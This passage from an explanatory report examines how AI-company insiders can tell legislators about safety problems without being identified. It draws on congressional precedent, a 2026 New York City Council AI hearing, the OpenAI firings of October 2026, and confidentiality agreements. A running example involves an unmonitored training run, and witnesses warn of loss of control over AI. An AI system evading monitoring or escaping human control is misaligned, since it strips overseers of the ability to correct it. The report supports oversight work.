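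The hearings led to a law, passed by Congress in July 1998, that reorganised the agency and listed offences for which it had to dismiss employees. Most of the independent checking of the testimony came after the law passed, and the results were mixed.

The claim about collection targets was the best supported. In January 1998 the agency's internal auditors reported that managers had widely used enforcement figures to judge their staff, which a 1988 law prohibited. The Government Accountability Office, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed several of the allegations in May 1999 but could not establish how common some practices were, including retaliation against whistleblowers, because the agency had not kept the necessary records.

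A separate GAO investigation, made public in 2000, examined criminal tax cases that witnesses had described to the committee, mostly during further hearings in 1998. GAO found no corroborating evidence that agents had pursued these taxpayers out of spite, and it judged the decisions to open the cases reasonable. Most of the taxpayers had told their stories under their own names. So in this episode named witnesses made some of the weakest claims, which written records did not support, while records confirmed the complaint about collection targets that hidden witnesses had helped to make.

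Long's experience suggests why the others wanted a screen. In April 1999 her managers warned her that she could lose her job for poor performance, and the IRS backed down after the warning became public. A screen would protect the engineer less than it protected the tax employees. The IRS had roughly 100,000 employees, many of whom could have described pressure to meet targets. If the engineer described the unmonitored run from behind a screen, the public would not recognise her, but her employer could still narrow the source to twelve people.

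### "Whistleblower X"

In 2023 an IRS criminal investigator testified to Congress in private and then, within seven weeks, in public. On 1 June he gave a transcribed interview to the House Ways and Means Committee about the tax investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. He and his supervisor, Gary Shapley, said that Justice Department officials had slowed the case and obstructed charges. Federal law keeps tax information secret but allows people with access to it to report misconduct to the committees that handle tax. The committee had to vote before it could publish his testimony, and on 22 June it voted 25 to 18, along party lines, to do so. It called him "Whistleblower X" in the published transcript. On 19 July he gave his name, Joseph Ziegler, at a public hearing of the House Oversight Committee.

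The label kept his name from the public for about four weeks after publication, but his employer could probably tell who he was. The transcript showed that he had opened the investigation in 2018 and worked on it for years, and the agency knew whom it had assigned. The engineer's employer could probably identify her too if a transcript called her "Witness A" but described her part in setting up the run.

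However, the closed interview gave Ziegler time. Both parties' lawyers had questioned him in detail before he appeared on camera, and he had seen how the public reacted to his account before he put his name to it. The engineer could also give a closed interview first and then decide against going public, which she could not undo.

Knowing his name did not settle the dispute. David Weiss, the prosecutor in charge, denied that anyone had blocked him from bringing charges. Hunter Biden's guilty plea to nine tax charges in September 2024 supports the investigators' view that the evidence was strong, but it doesn't explain why the case took so long.

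### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, insiders from AI companies testified before the New York City Council. The hearing covered the risks of AI and ten bills, including one to pay whistleblowers a share of fines. Beforehand, Council Speaker Julie Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

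The best-known witnesses were three former employees, all of whom gave their names. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, testified voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared under subpoena. A subpoena does not necessarily mean that a witness is reluctant, since willing witnesses sometimes ask for one so that they can tell a former employer they had no choice.

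Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives. Meta had already accepted when Menin's office warned Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that it might subpoena them, and those three agreed only after that warning, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit did not attend despite a subpoena, and the city is taking legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

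Press accounts of the hearing mention no current employee who testified anonymously. The only current employees they name are the four the companies chose to send. This is weak evidence about how many people accepted Menin's offer, because someone who spoke privately to her office would not appear in a news story or on a witness list. The accounts do show that the insiders who spoke most prominently in public had already left their jobs, and KSAT describes them as recently departed.

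The former employees offered different kinds of evidence. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He also thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Turner gave a more specific account of trying to change a Google contract with the Pentagon. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. According to Turner, two senior policy executives were still evaluating the proposals when Google signed. Google can confirm or deny most of his account from its own files, but checking Coxon's remark about code would require a study of several companies.

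The companies' answers were much less specific. When Menin asked their representatives to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she did not know and that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable. A council member who had spoken in confidence to someone like the engineer could have asked a narrower question, such as whether any of the four companies had trained an agent with its monitoring off in the past year. The representatives were under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), so lying would have been risky. Policy executives might truthfully have said that they did not know, but the Council could then have asked for a written answer.

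#### What the Council could promise

Menin could promise that her office would try to keep a name secret, but New York law limits how far she could guarantee it. The state's Open Meetings Law applies to the Council and allows closed sessions only for listed reasons, including matters that would imperil public safety if disclosed and matters that may reveal an informer's identity. The Council might use either reason to hear the engineer in closed session, though neither clearly covers an employee who reports lawful conduct at a private company.

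Files are a bigger problem because New York's freedom of information law covers the City Council, while no such law covers Congress. The engineer's employer could therefore ask the Council for records of its contacts with AI workers. Council staff could withhold her name on the grounds that releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, and perhaps withhold some technical details as trade secrets. The company could challenge this in court, and the engineer would depend on city lawyers to argue for her. A conversation that leaves no file with her name in it would be safer than a written submission marked "confidential".

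An employee who testified publicly with her name withheld might also be identified by her wording. The tax employees of 1997 did not face this problem. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from the civic technology group BetaNYC, includes audio, captions and the timing of individual words for an entire session that lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers. Such a record is valuable to the public, but an employer could search it for internal jargon and compare a hidden witness's phrasing with years of workplace messages, even if her voice were altered.

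Turner, Kokotajlo and the company representatives all appeared remotely rather than at City Hall, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. A video link would let a council easily keep a witness off camera and would spare her from walking past reporters at the door, but the council would still need to know who she was.

### Whether to believe an unnamed witness

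A serious objection to all of this is that the public can't find out whether an unnamed witness worked on the system she describes, lost a promotion the month before or has shares in a competitor. The manager she accuses may not know enough to defend himself. She also risks less by exaggerating, because future employers won't know she told a false story. People outside the committee have to trust its judgement of her, and the party-line vote to publish the tax investigators' transcripts suggests they might readily suspect its motives.

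A committee can partly address doubts about an anonymous witness because it usually knows her name. It can check her employment and finances, and refer her for prosecution if she lies. Staff from the party that dislikes her story can question her as hard as they want. The committee can also publish what it knows about her possible motives without naming her, for example that she still holds shares in the company and has no disciplinary record.

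For some claims, the witness's identity hardly matters. If the settings file for the training run shows that the monitor was off, and the alert log is empty for those hours, the committee can establish what happened without judging the character of the engineer who reported it. The committee does have to make sure that the records are genuine, preferably by obtaining the company's own copies. It could then leave her out of its report. The complaint about collection targets at the IRS held up similarly, because auditors could check it against the agency's paperwork.

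This works less well for judgements. If Coxon's belief that humanity will probably lose control of AI persuades people, it is partly because they know where he worked and what he gave up by leaving. The same prediction from an unnamed witness would carry very little weight. Anonymity therefore weakens an insider's testimony much more when her main message is a forecast than when she can point to a document.

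Records can show that monitoring was off, but the engineer's explanation of whether that was dangerous depends on her expertise. The committee could ask a named outside expert to assess the published facts, so that the public can examine that person's qualifications. If the company kept no logs of the run, or has since deleted them, the committee would have only her word against a denial. The committee could reasonably treat her testimony as grounds for more questions, but it would be unfair to present that testimony as a finding against the company.

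## How an insider's identity can come out

By now the engineer's name may be in a congressional office's correspondence system, a case file and the transcript of a closed interview. Someone in Congress could reveal it, or a court could order someone who knows it to answer questions. Her employer could also work it out without those records, and this is probably the greatest risk, since only twelve people knew that the monitor was off.

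### Leaks from the legislature

No federal statute clearly makes it a crime for a member of Congress or an aide to name an insider at a private company. The existing duties of secrecy are House and Senate rules, which each chamber enforces against its own members and staff, and a source cannot enforce them in court.

The House adopted clause 21, its ban on publicly exposing whistleblowers, in January 2021. The Washington Times (2021) connected the proposal with the unnamed official whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In February 2020 Senator Rand Paul had read out the name of the person suspected of being that official on the Senate floor. Clause 21 would not have stopped him, because he is a senator. Steny Hoyer, then the House majority leader, wrote that members who reveal whistleblowers' identities "must face consequences", according to Whistleblower Network News'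 *Proposed House rule prohibits House members from disclosing the identity*. The National Whistleblower Center explains that the House can expel, censure, reprimand or fine anyone who breaks the rule.

The whistleblower should get advance notice if possible, along with the chair's written reasons, before a committee votes to override the ban, according to the clause in the U.S. House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The chair can skip the notice if it would endanger an investigation. So a whistleblower might have a few days to find a lawyer, but she could not veto the decision.

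Clause 21 may not cover the engineer, so she may not get even that much, but an office can promise her more in its own policy. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022) commits an office to interpret those laws generously, and it treats a unique set of facts as identifying even without a name. It also cites a House security policy that requires extra protection for anything a source provides in confidence. The House policy applies to the engineer's file whichever law covers her report, but it mainly concerns encryption and access, and it gives her no right to sue.

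The Senate's rule on confidential business covers more people than clause 21 does, but the Senate has had trouble finding out who broke it. In September 1991 Anita Hill, a law professor, told Senate Judiciary Committee staff in confidence that Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually harassed her when she worked for him. Thomas denied it. Newsday and National Public Radio reported her allegation in early October, and within a week she testified on national television. The Senate appointed a special counsel, Peter Fleming, to find the source of the leak, but he reported in May 1992 that he could not. The two reporters had refused to answer his questions, and the leaders of the Senate Rules Committee declined to compel them.

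Prosecutors mainly pursue leaks of classified information, and even then they may charge the leaker with something other than the leak. James Wolfe, who handled security for the Senate Intelligence Committee, went to prison for two months after pleading guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. The engineer's information is not classified, so the FBI would have little reason to look for an aide who leaked her name.

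### After a leak

The engineer could complain to the relevant chamber's ethics committee. The Senate committee accepts complaints from anyone. The House committee needs a member to vouch for an outsider's complaint, but a separate body, the Office of Congressional Conduct, takes information from the public and can refer a case to the committee. Clause 20 of the House code forbids members and staff to retaliate against anyone who gives the Ethics Committee truthful information, so an aide who saw the leak and reports it has some protection. None of these bodies can compensate the engineer.

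She is unlikely to get compensation from a court either. The Constitution makes members and their staff immune from lawsuits if a member names her in a floor speech or a committee prints her name in a report. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued over a House committee report that named schoolchildren and described their poor marks and bad behaviour. The Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune, but left open the possibility of suing the officials who had printed the report and distributed it to the public.

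If an aide gives the engineer's name to a reporter, that immunity does not apply. But when someone sues a federal employee over an act within the scope of the job, a 1988 law normally makes the United States the defendant instead. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this law to a congressman's remarks to a newspaper about an organisation with offices near his home. If the law also covered the aide's disclosure, the engineer would be suing the government under a statute that excludes claims such as libel and interference with a contract.

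It would help an insider whose identity has come out to ask the legislator's office what was disclosed, who received it and when, and to find a lawyer before her employer calls her in. If her name was published, she at least won't have to prove in a retaliation case that her employer knew she was the source.

### Court orders and the Speech or Debate Clause

Suppose a member's letter mentions the unmonitored run, and the company wants to know who told Congress. It could sue an unnamed "Doe" in California for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, then subpoena anyone who might know the person's name, possibly including the congressional office.

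The office would rely on the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, the basis of legislative privilege in Congress. Under it, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. The courts have extended this protection to most of the work that goes into legislating and holding hearings.

*Gravel v. United States* (1972) extended the protection of the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause to congressional aides. On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a subcommittee meeting, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers (a secret government history of the Vietnam War) and put the rest into the record. He also arranged for a private publisher to print them. A grand jury investigating the leak of the papers summoned his aide, Leonard Rodberg. The Supreme Court held that the Clause protects an aide's work if it would protect the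 same work done by the senator. The grand jury could not question Rodberg about what happened at the meeting, but it could question him about the deal with the publisher, because that was not legislative work.

A less familiar part of the ruling matters more to a source, because the Court said that Rodberg had no privilege against questions about how the secret papers had reached the senator, provided the questions did not concern a legislative act. Those papers were highly classified, and the grand jury was investigating possible crimes. The engineer's case is different unless prosecutors suspect her of stealing trade secrets. Even so, an office has no basis in *Gravel* for promising her that a court could never ask an aide who she is.

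The Clause also prevents a company from suing to stop a committee's inquiry. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses and newspapers for soldiers who opposed the Vietnam War. The group sued the senators and held up the subpoena for nearly five years. The Supreme Court then ruled that the Clause barred the suit, because issuing a subpoena for an authorised inquiry is legislative work, whatever the senators' motives. Under this ruling, the engineer's employer could not get a judge to make a committee drop its inquiry or explain why it had asked about a particular run.

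Legislators lose this protection when they take the same material to the public. In 1975, Senator William Proxmire gave his satirical award for wasteful spending to agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression in monkeys, and Hutchinson sued him for defamation. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Clause would cover a speech in the Senate but not the newsletters and press release in which Proxmire had repeated his criticism. If a member accuses a manager by name in a press release, the manager's lawyers can argue that the Clause does not cover questions about the release. The 1988 law would probably end the manager's suit against the member, but the manager could still sue the engineer.

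*Brown & Williamson v. Williams* (1995) is the case closest to the engineer's situation. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm, had copied thousands of pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Copies reached two congressmen, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden, and the company subpoenaed the congressmen for them. The company argued that Williams had stolen the papers and that it wanted them for its dispute with him, not to interfere with Congress. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the subpoenas because anyone who sees what documents Congress is studying can learn what Congress is doing, even if they want the documents for another purpose.

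### Gaps in the privilege

In 2011 the appeals court for California and other western states rejected the Washington court's view of documents in a corruption case against Representative Rick Renzi. It held that the Clause does not in itself keep documents secret from criminal investigators. A company's civil subpoena for files kept in Washington would usually come before judges there. The outcome is less clear if the engineer dealt only with a member's district office in California.

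Courts also disagree about information that a member gathers informally. In *Miller v. Transamerican Press* (1983), the Ninth Circuit protected a former congressman from questions about an article he had placed in the Congressional Record, and treated gathering information for possible legislation as protected work. In 2023, in a dispute over messages on a phone that the FBI had seized from Representative Scott Perry, the D.C. Circuit held that the Speech or Debate Clause covers only some of a member's informal enquiries. A judge later let investigators see most of the messages. The engineer's communications are therefore more likely to be protected if she talks to the staff of a committee with an authorised inquiry than if she messages a member who has no inquiry under way.

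The privilege belongs to the member, so an aide can use it only on the member's behalf, and the engineer cannot use it to stop the member from answering the company's questions. House rules require a member who receives a subpoena to notify the Speaker, who announces it to the House. The engineer should also ask the office to tell her about any subpoena before it replies.

The privilege also does not cover her own phone or testimony. If the company sues her by name, it can demand her messages to congressional staff and ask her under oath whether she has contacted a legislator. She could object that the question intrudes on her right to petition the government, and a judge might limit it, but no settled rule lets her refuse to answer. A false answer could be perjury. Similarly, the congressmen's privilege did not release Williams from a Kentucky court's order not to disclose the tobacco papers.

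A company can also seek records from the firms that carry a suspect's messages. After websites published details of an unreleased Apple product in 2004, Apple sued unnamed defendants and subpoenaed one site's email provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court held that federal law forbids email providers from handing over the contents of messages in a civil case. The same law does not stop a phone company from handing over a list of the numbers a suspect called. Signal's published replies to several subpoenas contain little more than the dates when an account was created and last connected, so the fullest record of a Signal conversation is on the participants' phones.

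The engineer can set her messages to disappear, as many people do for privacy. But once she has reason to expect a lawsuit, she must normally preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise her if she lets a timer delete it.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) advises staff to communicate through a whistleblower's lawyer whenever possible, so that attorney-client privilege applies. The privilege probably does not protect a message that the lawyer forwards to Congress, because the whistleblower meant a third party to read it. The guidance also suggests meeting in person or communicating by mail, which would leave fewer records on the whistleblower's phone.

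### State legislatures, city councils and open-records laws

The Speech or Debate Clause protects only Congress. Most state constitutions have a similar clause, but California's does not, and legislators there depend on narrower statutes and court decisions. Federal courts give all state legislators weaker protection than they give members of Congress. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a Tennessee state senator accused of taking bribes could not keep evidence of his legislative acts out of his federal criminal trial. In civil cases, federal judges often weigh a state legislator's privilege against the other side's need for the evidence. An employer suing under the federal trade secrets law could argue that it had no other way to identify the source.

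City councillors are in a similar position. *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998) made local legislators immune from federal civil rights suits over their legislative acts. But immunity from being sued does not automatically include a right to withhold evidence from someone else's lawsuit, and courts disagree on how far local legislators have that right. A New York City Council member could promise the engineer that they would resist a subpoena, but could not be confident of winning.

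Open-records laws are a separate risk. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so the campaign group in *Judicial Watch v. Schiff* (2021) used the common-law right to inspect public documents to request subpoenas that a House committee had issued. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Speech or Debate Clause blocked the request.

If a congressional office sends the engineer's document to a federal agency, her employer may be able to obtain a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts generally treat a document as outside the Act if Congress made clear, when sending it, that it was keeping control of it. Even if the Act applies, the agency might withhold her name under the exemptions for personal privacy and for confidential sources in law-enforcement files, but an agency official who had never met her would make the first decision.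 If she agrees to a referral, she can ask staff to remove her details and mark the document as belonging to Congress before they send it.

California's Legislative Open Records Act lets the state legislature withhold both members' correspondence and communications from private citizens, but the New York City Council would have to rely on a general privacy exemption.

### How an employer searches for a source

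The engineer's employer can search its own systems within a day and list who opened the settings file, who looked up the run in the internal chat, and who emailed an address ending in house.gov. It might never seek a subpoena, because a lawsuit would take months and draw attention to the run.

Such records can quickly narrow a search, as a 2017 FBI affidavit shows. After a news site obtained a secret National Security Agency report, the agency found that six people had printed it. Only one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the news site from her work computer. Those emails were about a podcast, and she had sent the report itself by post. The engineer might likewise give herself away with a harmless message, such as a question to her representative's office about visiting Washington.

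Some employers also make small changes to each copy of a document so they can trace leaks. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences for each recipient. Congressional staff could therefore expose a source by quoting an internal message word for word, even one that hundreds of people had received, so it is safer to paraphrase.

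### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that such a search can reach employees' personal phones. The outside contact in that case was a safety researcher and evaluator, not a legislator, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat a report to Congress, but the same methods would work just as well against an employee who made one.

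On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three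 Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

At least one of them, Korbak, talked to outside evaluators as part of his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help study the logs, and Korbak told the Journal that he had communicated with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

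OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. A note from its research leaders, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in public, and said the firings were not about raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

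OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the fired employees mishandled. The Journal's sources pointed to model designs, while Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

All three researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, but says he first removed company secrets and got OpenAI's permission to speak to him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

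Wang received a different explanation, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to her account in Financial Express, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

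Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three leaked anything. Balesni's claim that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, reported by the Associated Press (2026), is just as hard to check. There is better evidence that the use of Signal contributed to the dismissals. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages when firing them. The spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which suggests that it was one reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

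OpenAI had an earlier case of this kind in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Constantin reports that on 29 October 2026 twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the three new dismissals and called the dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more cautious, pointing out that California law protects some reports to the government but not disclosures to private groups. That difference would matter to the engineer if her employer dismissed her.

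#### If the employer asks for her phone

The engineer's phone might list her contact as a congressional aide rather than a safety researcher. Even after every message had disappeared, the contact's name and the disappearing-message timer setting could still be visible. She could delete the whole conversation, but the aide's phone would keep a copy until the timer ran out there.

An employee can refuse to unlock her personal phone, since the company has no power to search it by force. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages and accounts, but it makes an exception for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, and a suspected leak would probably qualify. If eleven colleagues unlock their phones and she refuses, she will look suspicious. She can avoid part of the problem by never using the phone she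 carries to work for conversations with legislators.

Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has measured how common this fear is. But if employees stop talking to approved evaluators, anyone who still has an outside contact will attract more attention.

### The odds for one of twelve

A published detail can add to the engineer's risk by narrowing the list of suspects. Suppose a member of Congress releases a letter saying that the company trained a model with its monitor off, and only twelve people, including the engineer, knew this. If the letter had a single source among the twelve, and the employer initially has no reason to suspect one more than another, it should put the chance that the engineer was the source at 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent.

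Now suppose the letter adds that somebody switched the monitor off because it was slowing the run down. Suppose also that only four people knew this, including the engineer. If the detail came from the source, the other eight people are no longer suspects, and the chance that she is the source rises to 1 in 4.

Next, the employer remembers that one of the four had raised the matter with a manager. To use this clue, the employer has to estimate a number *k*, where someone who complained internally is *k* times as likely to tell Congress as someone who did not. If the engineer was the one who complained, the chance that she is the source becomes *k*/(*k* + 3), because she counts as *k* suspects and the others count as one each. If one of the other three complained, her chance is 1/(*k* + 3).

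| How much likelier an internal complainer is to be the source (*k*) | Engineer's chance if she complained | Engineer's chance if a colleague complained |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier (1) | 25% | 25% |
| 3 times | 50% | 17% |
| 5 times | 63% | 13% |
| 10 times | 77% | 8% |

Nobody knows the value of *k*, but it is probably above 1, since someone who has complained cares about the problem and may be frustrated that nothing happened. However, an employee who has complained also knows that she would be the first suspect, which might keep her quiet. The employer's guess at *k* matters more to her than the true value, and a manager who remembers an awkward meeting with her may guess a high value.

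The assumption that only four people knew the detail could also easily be wrong, because engineers talk at lunch. If there was a 1 in 10 chance that any one of the other eight had heard why the monitor was off, those eight together count as 0.8 of a suspect. This lowers the chance that the engineer is the source only slightly, from 25 to about 21 per cent after the letter, or from 63 to about 57 per cent if she had complained and *k* is 5.

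Two details together can narrow down the source more than either does alone. Suppose the letter also says that the run lasted 31 hours, which six of the twelve knew. If only the engineer and one colleague knew both facts, the chance that she is the source is 50 per cent before the employer considers any complaints. Staff who check each sentence of a letter separately could miss this, because neither detail looks dangerous by itself. The engineer is better placed to spot it if she can see the whole draft.

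A more general letter would help her much more than gossip. If the office asked about every monitoring gap in the past year, and sixty people knew of at least one, the chance that she was the source would start at under 2 per cent. But the company would also find it easier to give a vague answer to such a broad question.

These percentages measure suspicion, and an employer can act without being certain. It might question all four people who knew why the monitor was off and ask to see their phones. It might also settle on the wrong person. In the last row of the table, the employer would see a 77 per cent chance that the source is the colleague who complained internally, although he has told nobody outside the company. The engineer may want to consider the risk to him before she lets the office publish the detail that only four people knew.

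## What an employee may reveal despite a confidentiality agreement

The engineer may have broken a contract by talking to Congress, even if nobody works out that she did. She probably signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined the company, and it probably covers the unmonitored run. Companies define confidential information broadly. Meta's Code of Conduct (2026) lists processes, budgets and internal conversations about content decisions as confidential, and requires staff who are unsure whether something is confidential to assume that it is.

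A non-disclosure agreement restricts which facts someone can share, while a non-disparagement agreement can prevent them from criticizing the company even if they use only public information. Some companies also tie these agreements to company equity, which often makes up much of an AI researcher's pay.

If the engineer's employer sued her over a private conversation with a congressional aide, it might struggle to prove that the conversation had cost it money, and courts normally award contract damages only for a loss. But she would still have to pay a lawyer. Terms that let a company cancel equity are more frightening, because the company can act on them without suing first.

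### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Vox revealed these terms that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified in New York, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he risked nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but someone who turns down an exit agreement is normally still bound by the confidentiality terms they accepted on joining.

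The thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously, asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, but did not include legislators. The letter accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

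In a letter of 1 July to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the unnamed insiders who had complained about OpenAI alleged that its agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. Five senators then wrote to OpenAI, asking it to promise not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, Whistleblower Network News reported. In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate, they also asked whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its own suppliers.

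Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would have shown whether the company had used the alleged consent requirement. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July, but the company had not provided them, according to a Washington Post article republished by the Press Herald.

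In response, OpenAI told the newspaper that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May. Altman said the company had also dropped its right to cancel vested equity and had never used it. Even if that is true, the threat of losing equity could have persuaded people to sign. AIWI notes that OpenAI's release did not cover former employees whose non-disparagement terms also bound the company. It adds that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

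### Company policies on reports to legislators

Of the five companies compared here, only OpenAI has a published policy that expressly allows reports to legislators. An earlier version, published in October 2024, allowed employees to report to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations", which does not describe Congress (OpenAI, 2024).

The 12 January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy adds "legislative authorities such as Congress". Employees do not have to notify the company first, and OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. The policy also covers safety concerns that involve no breach of law, and its examples include weaknesses in monitoring. If the engineer worked for OpenAI, the policy would cover almost exactly what she wants to report. It is less clear whether one member's personal office counts as a "legislative authority",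 but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an employee may tell Congress but not its members.

However, this promise may not be enforceable. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that company policies do not normally create legal rights, and that employment contracts usually leave management free to dismiss people. The engineer would want her lawyer to check whether her confidentiality agreement contains the same exception as the policy. If it doesn't, she could still show a court the policy as evidence that OpenAI had given her permission.

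Meta's code allows employees to give "a government agency" information and documents about a possible legal violation, without telling the company. Google's Code of Conduct, last updated in January 2024, has a similar rule for staff who believe someone has broken the law. Neither rule names legislators as recipients or covers dangers that don't involve a legal violation. Google DeepMind had no published whistleblowing policy of its own when AIWI reviewed the companies in January 2026.

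A member of Congress may not count as a government agency. In *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), a case about the false-statements law, the Supreme Court held that a federal court was neither a "department" nor an "agency", and rejected an older ruling that had treated Congress as a department. An employee could reply that a company's code is not a statute and that ordinary readers think of Congress as part of the government. California courts can also resolve unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it, but few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

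Anthropic has published less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a policy on internal reporting of suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. In July 2026, Anthropic publicly listed three reporting channels, all internal. Its full policy may also allow external reporting, since Anthropic described protections for it in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

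xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to employees. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it allowed reports to Congress. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, rates only OpenAI as having made its whistleblowing policy and system public.

### Reports to the SEC

Federal law overrides confidentiality agreements for some reports. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Whistleblower Network News' *Grassley Demands Answers from Meta on Use of NDAs to Silence Whistleblowers* quotes the rule's specific ban on "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" for this purpose.

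A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In 2015 the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up rewards for reporting to the SEC.

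The rule would help the engineer only if she went to the SEC and the matter involved securities. For example, her employer might have misled investors by telling them it monitored every training run. The rule would not protect her if she told a congressional aide the same thing. Grassley nevertheless cited the rule when he wrote to Meta about Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who had testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. He argued that her severance agreement broke the rule by stopping her from claiming an SEC reward. A month before the hearing, an arbitrator had ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company.

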